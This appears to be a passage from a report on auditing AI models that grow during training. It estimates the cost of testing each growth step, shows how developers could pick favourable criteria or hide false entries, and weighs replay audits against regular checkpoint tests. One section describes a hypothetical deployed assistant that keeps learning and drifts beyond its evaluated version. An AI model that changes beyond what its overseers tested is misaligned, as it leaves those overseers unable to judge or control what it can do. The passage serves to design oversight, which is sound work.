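The entry would also need to state the normal variation between random seeds, since differences of 6 or 7 points could be chance.

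### The load for 4 and 4,000 growth steps

Each growth step in this example requires eight full sets of tests: one before growth, three on the enlarged model at later times, three on the copy without the addition, and one with the addition switched off. Suppose a set contains 20 capability tests and takes an evaluator one week, because the evaluator must try different prompts and tools. Suppose also that the training run uses 13.36 trillion tokens, as InfiX-V1's did, and that each comparison copy trains on 400 billion.

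| | 4 growth steps | 4,000 growth steps |
|---|---|---|
| Full sets of tests | 32 | 32,000 |
| Evaluators' time | 32 weeks | 615 years |
| Training for comparison copies | 1.6 trillion tokens | 1,600 trillion tokens |
| Compared with the main run | 12% | 120 times as much |
| Final comparisons of test scores | 80 | 80,000 |
| Expected false alarms at a rate of 1% | About 1 | 800 |

The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If they all worked on nothing else, they could finish the tests for four growth steps in under a week, but the tests for 4,000 steps would take them about 17 years.

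Automated tests would reduce the time but would not solve the other problems. With 4,000 growth steps, the model would grow every 3.3 billion tokens, so about 120 more steps would follow each addition before its final measurement. A developer who waited for each final measurement before growing the model again could fit only 33 growth steps into the whole run. SoftModel had a similar limit because it tested one candidate at a time. It could accept an addition only once every 30,000 to 40,000 examples, and networks fell behind when new categories arrived faster than that.

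Testing additions in blocks would be a practical compromise. Forty blocks of 100 additions would need 320 sets of tests, but the auditor would learn only which block a capability came with. Growing a network in very few steps creates a different problem, because four predictions are too few to judge whether a rule predicts gains well, whereas forty would provide a meaningful track record.

### A criterion chosen to suit the result

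A developer can make growth look justified by, for example, choosing a low threshold, a favourable validation set or a convenient time to measure the gain. Such choices mattered in one of Xie's experiments, which tested whether networks that keep learning retain their early lessons better than frozen ones. The learning network did better in two of five runs when judged by the lowest score each network ever reached, but at least as well in all five when judged by how long each stayed close to its starting level. Xie changed the measure between rounds, disclosed both results, and argued that the original measure rewarded networks for not changing. That may be right, but a less open developer could have reported only the second result.

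The best protection is to give the auditor the growth rule, the thresholds and the list of tests before training begins. A developer may have good reasons to change them later, but each change should have its own dated entry.

The record must also include rejected additions. Suppose a useless addition has a 5% chance of passing the held-out test. If a developer tries 20 of them independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass (1 − 0.95²⁰). An auditor who knew only about the successful attempt would think the evidence was much stronger than it was. The developer could also use fresh held-out examples for each attempt, or require a larger margin after many failures.

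### True entries that explain little

An accurate entry can still fail to explain a capability. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that audit trails provide "chronological and structural traceability but not causal explanation". In the sample entry, the copy without the new layers does give causal evidence that those layers helped with exploits, but it does not show what they do or whether the model could soon have learned the same skill without them.

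How much a complete record can explain depends on the model. In *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance*, Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues (2026) saved the data, preparation steps and final formula for a simple straight-line model. They followed the record in a spreadsheet and got the same formula, so a reader could work out any prediction by hand. For a small classifier, the record was not enough to simulate the model's behaviour, so they relied on examples of how changing an input would change the answer. A language model with billions of parameters would be much harder still to simulate from its record.

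The most useful entries would therefore include predictions that could turn out to be wrong. An auditor could check an entry such as "These layers should raise mathematics scores by at least five points more than in the copy without them, and should not affect exploit writing", whereas "Added capacity because the loss stalled" rules out almost nothing. In the example, the prediction about exploit writing would have failed, and the auditor would have learned more from that failure than from the trigger.

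### Replaying an entry

Since a hash chain cannot detect entries that were false from the start, an auditor would need to repeat some of the work. The developer would supply the checkpoint from just before a growth step, along with the code, the data in their original order and the random seeds. The auditor would rerun the growth rule, confirm that it proposed the same addition, and train the model long enough to check the first measured gain. Replaying 10 billion tokens would repeat less than 0.1% of a 13.36-trillion-token run.

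Replay can also uncover honest mistakes, since even an intact log can come from faulty software. In one SoftModel experiment, a counter was set to track an event name that did not exist, and its automatic test passed anyway. In another, a programming error overwrote the saved version that the system was supposed to return to, and a badly damaged network went into use.

An auditor could replay every growth step if there were only a few. If there were 4,000, the auditor could replay a random sample, chosen after the developer had locked the record. If 5% of the entries were false, a sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only one entry were false, the chance would be 1.5%. Random replay would discourage widespread cheating, but it would probably miss a single false entry about a dangerous capability.

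Xie's runs give identical results every time, which makes them easy to check. Large training runs may give different results each time, because chips can add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. The auditor would then have to accept small differences, and a developer could hide small changes within that margin.

### Learning after release

Some systems may keep changing after the record's last training entry. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a coding assistant that updates its weights as people use it. It might learn how to exploit software flaws from conversations with security researchers, or become less likely to refuse requests because users who object to refusals are usually honest. Neither change would require a growth step. According to the essay, published in January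 2026, leading models did not yet learn this way and would not for some time.

The essay suggests detailed logs of what a model learns after release, and new tests whenever it differs too much from the version evaluators examined. A growth record could include these post-release updates as a second type of entry. SoftModel already requires a change to existing weights to pass the same held-out test as a new neuron. But its tests measure accuracy, and a model could become more accurate and more dangerous at the same time.

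### More checkpoint tests instead

A simpler alternative to the proposal is to train an ordinary model and test it more often. Suppose an auditor can run 32 full sets of tests. Spread evenly over a run of 13.36 trillion tokens, they would come about every 420 billion tokens. If the auditor instead grouped them around four growth steps, as in the sample entry, the gaps between the last test after one step and the first test before the next would average about 2.3 trillion tokens. Evenly spaced tests would usually detect a capability much sooner if it appeared during one of those gaps.

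Saved checkpoints also let an auditor find out when a known capability appeared using only a few tests. Suppose a model fails a test at one checkpoint and passes it at a later one, with 1,000 checkpoints saved in between. The auditor tests the middle checkpoint, keeps the half in which the change must have happened, and repeats. Ten tests are enough to find the first checkpoint that passes, as long as every later checkpoint also passes. This works equally well for models that never grow.

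One advantage of growth steps over regular testing is that they provide a natural comparison between copies with and without a particular addition. But developers can make such comparisons without growth. For example, a developer who adds a large amount of computer code to the training data could continue training a copy without it, then compare the two models' exploit-writing scores. For an ordinary model, a few such comparisons and a log of changes to the data, learning rate and training method might explain as much as a growth record.

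A fair comparison would use models for which researchers already know when each capability appeared. One group of auditors would use the growth record to choose which checkpoints to test, and another would run the same number of tests at regular intervals. Researchers would then compare how many capabilities each group found and how long after they appeared. A third group could run half of its tests at regular intervals and use the growth record to choose checkpoints for the rest. If this group did no better than the group that tested only at regular intervals, the growth record would not be helping auditors decide when to test.
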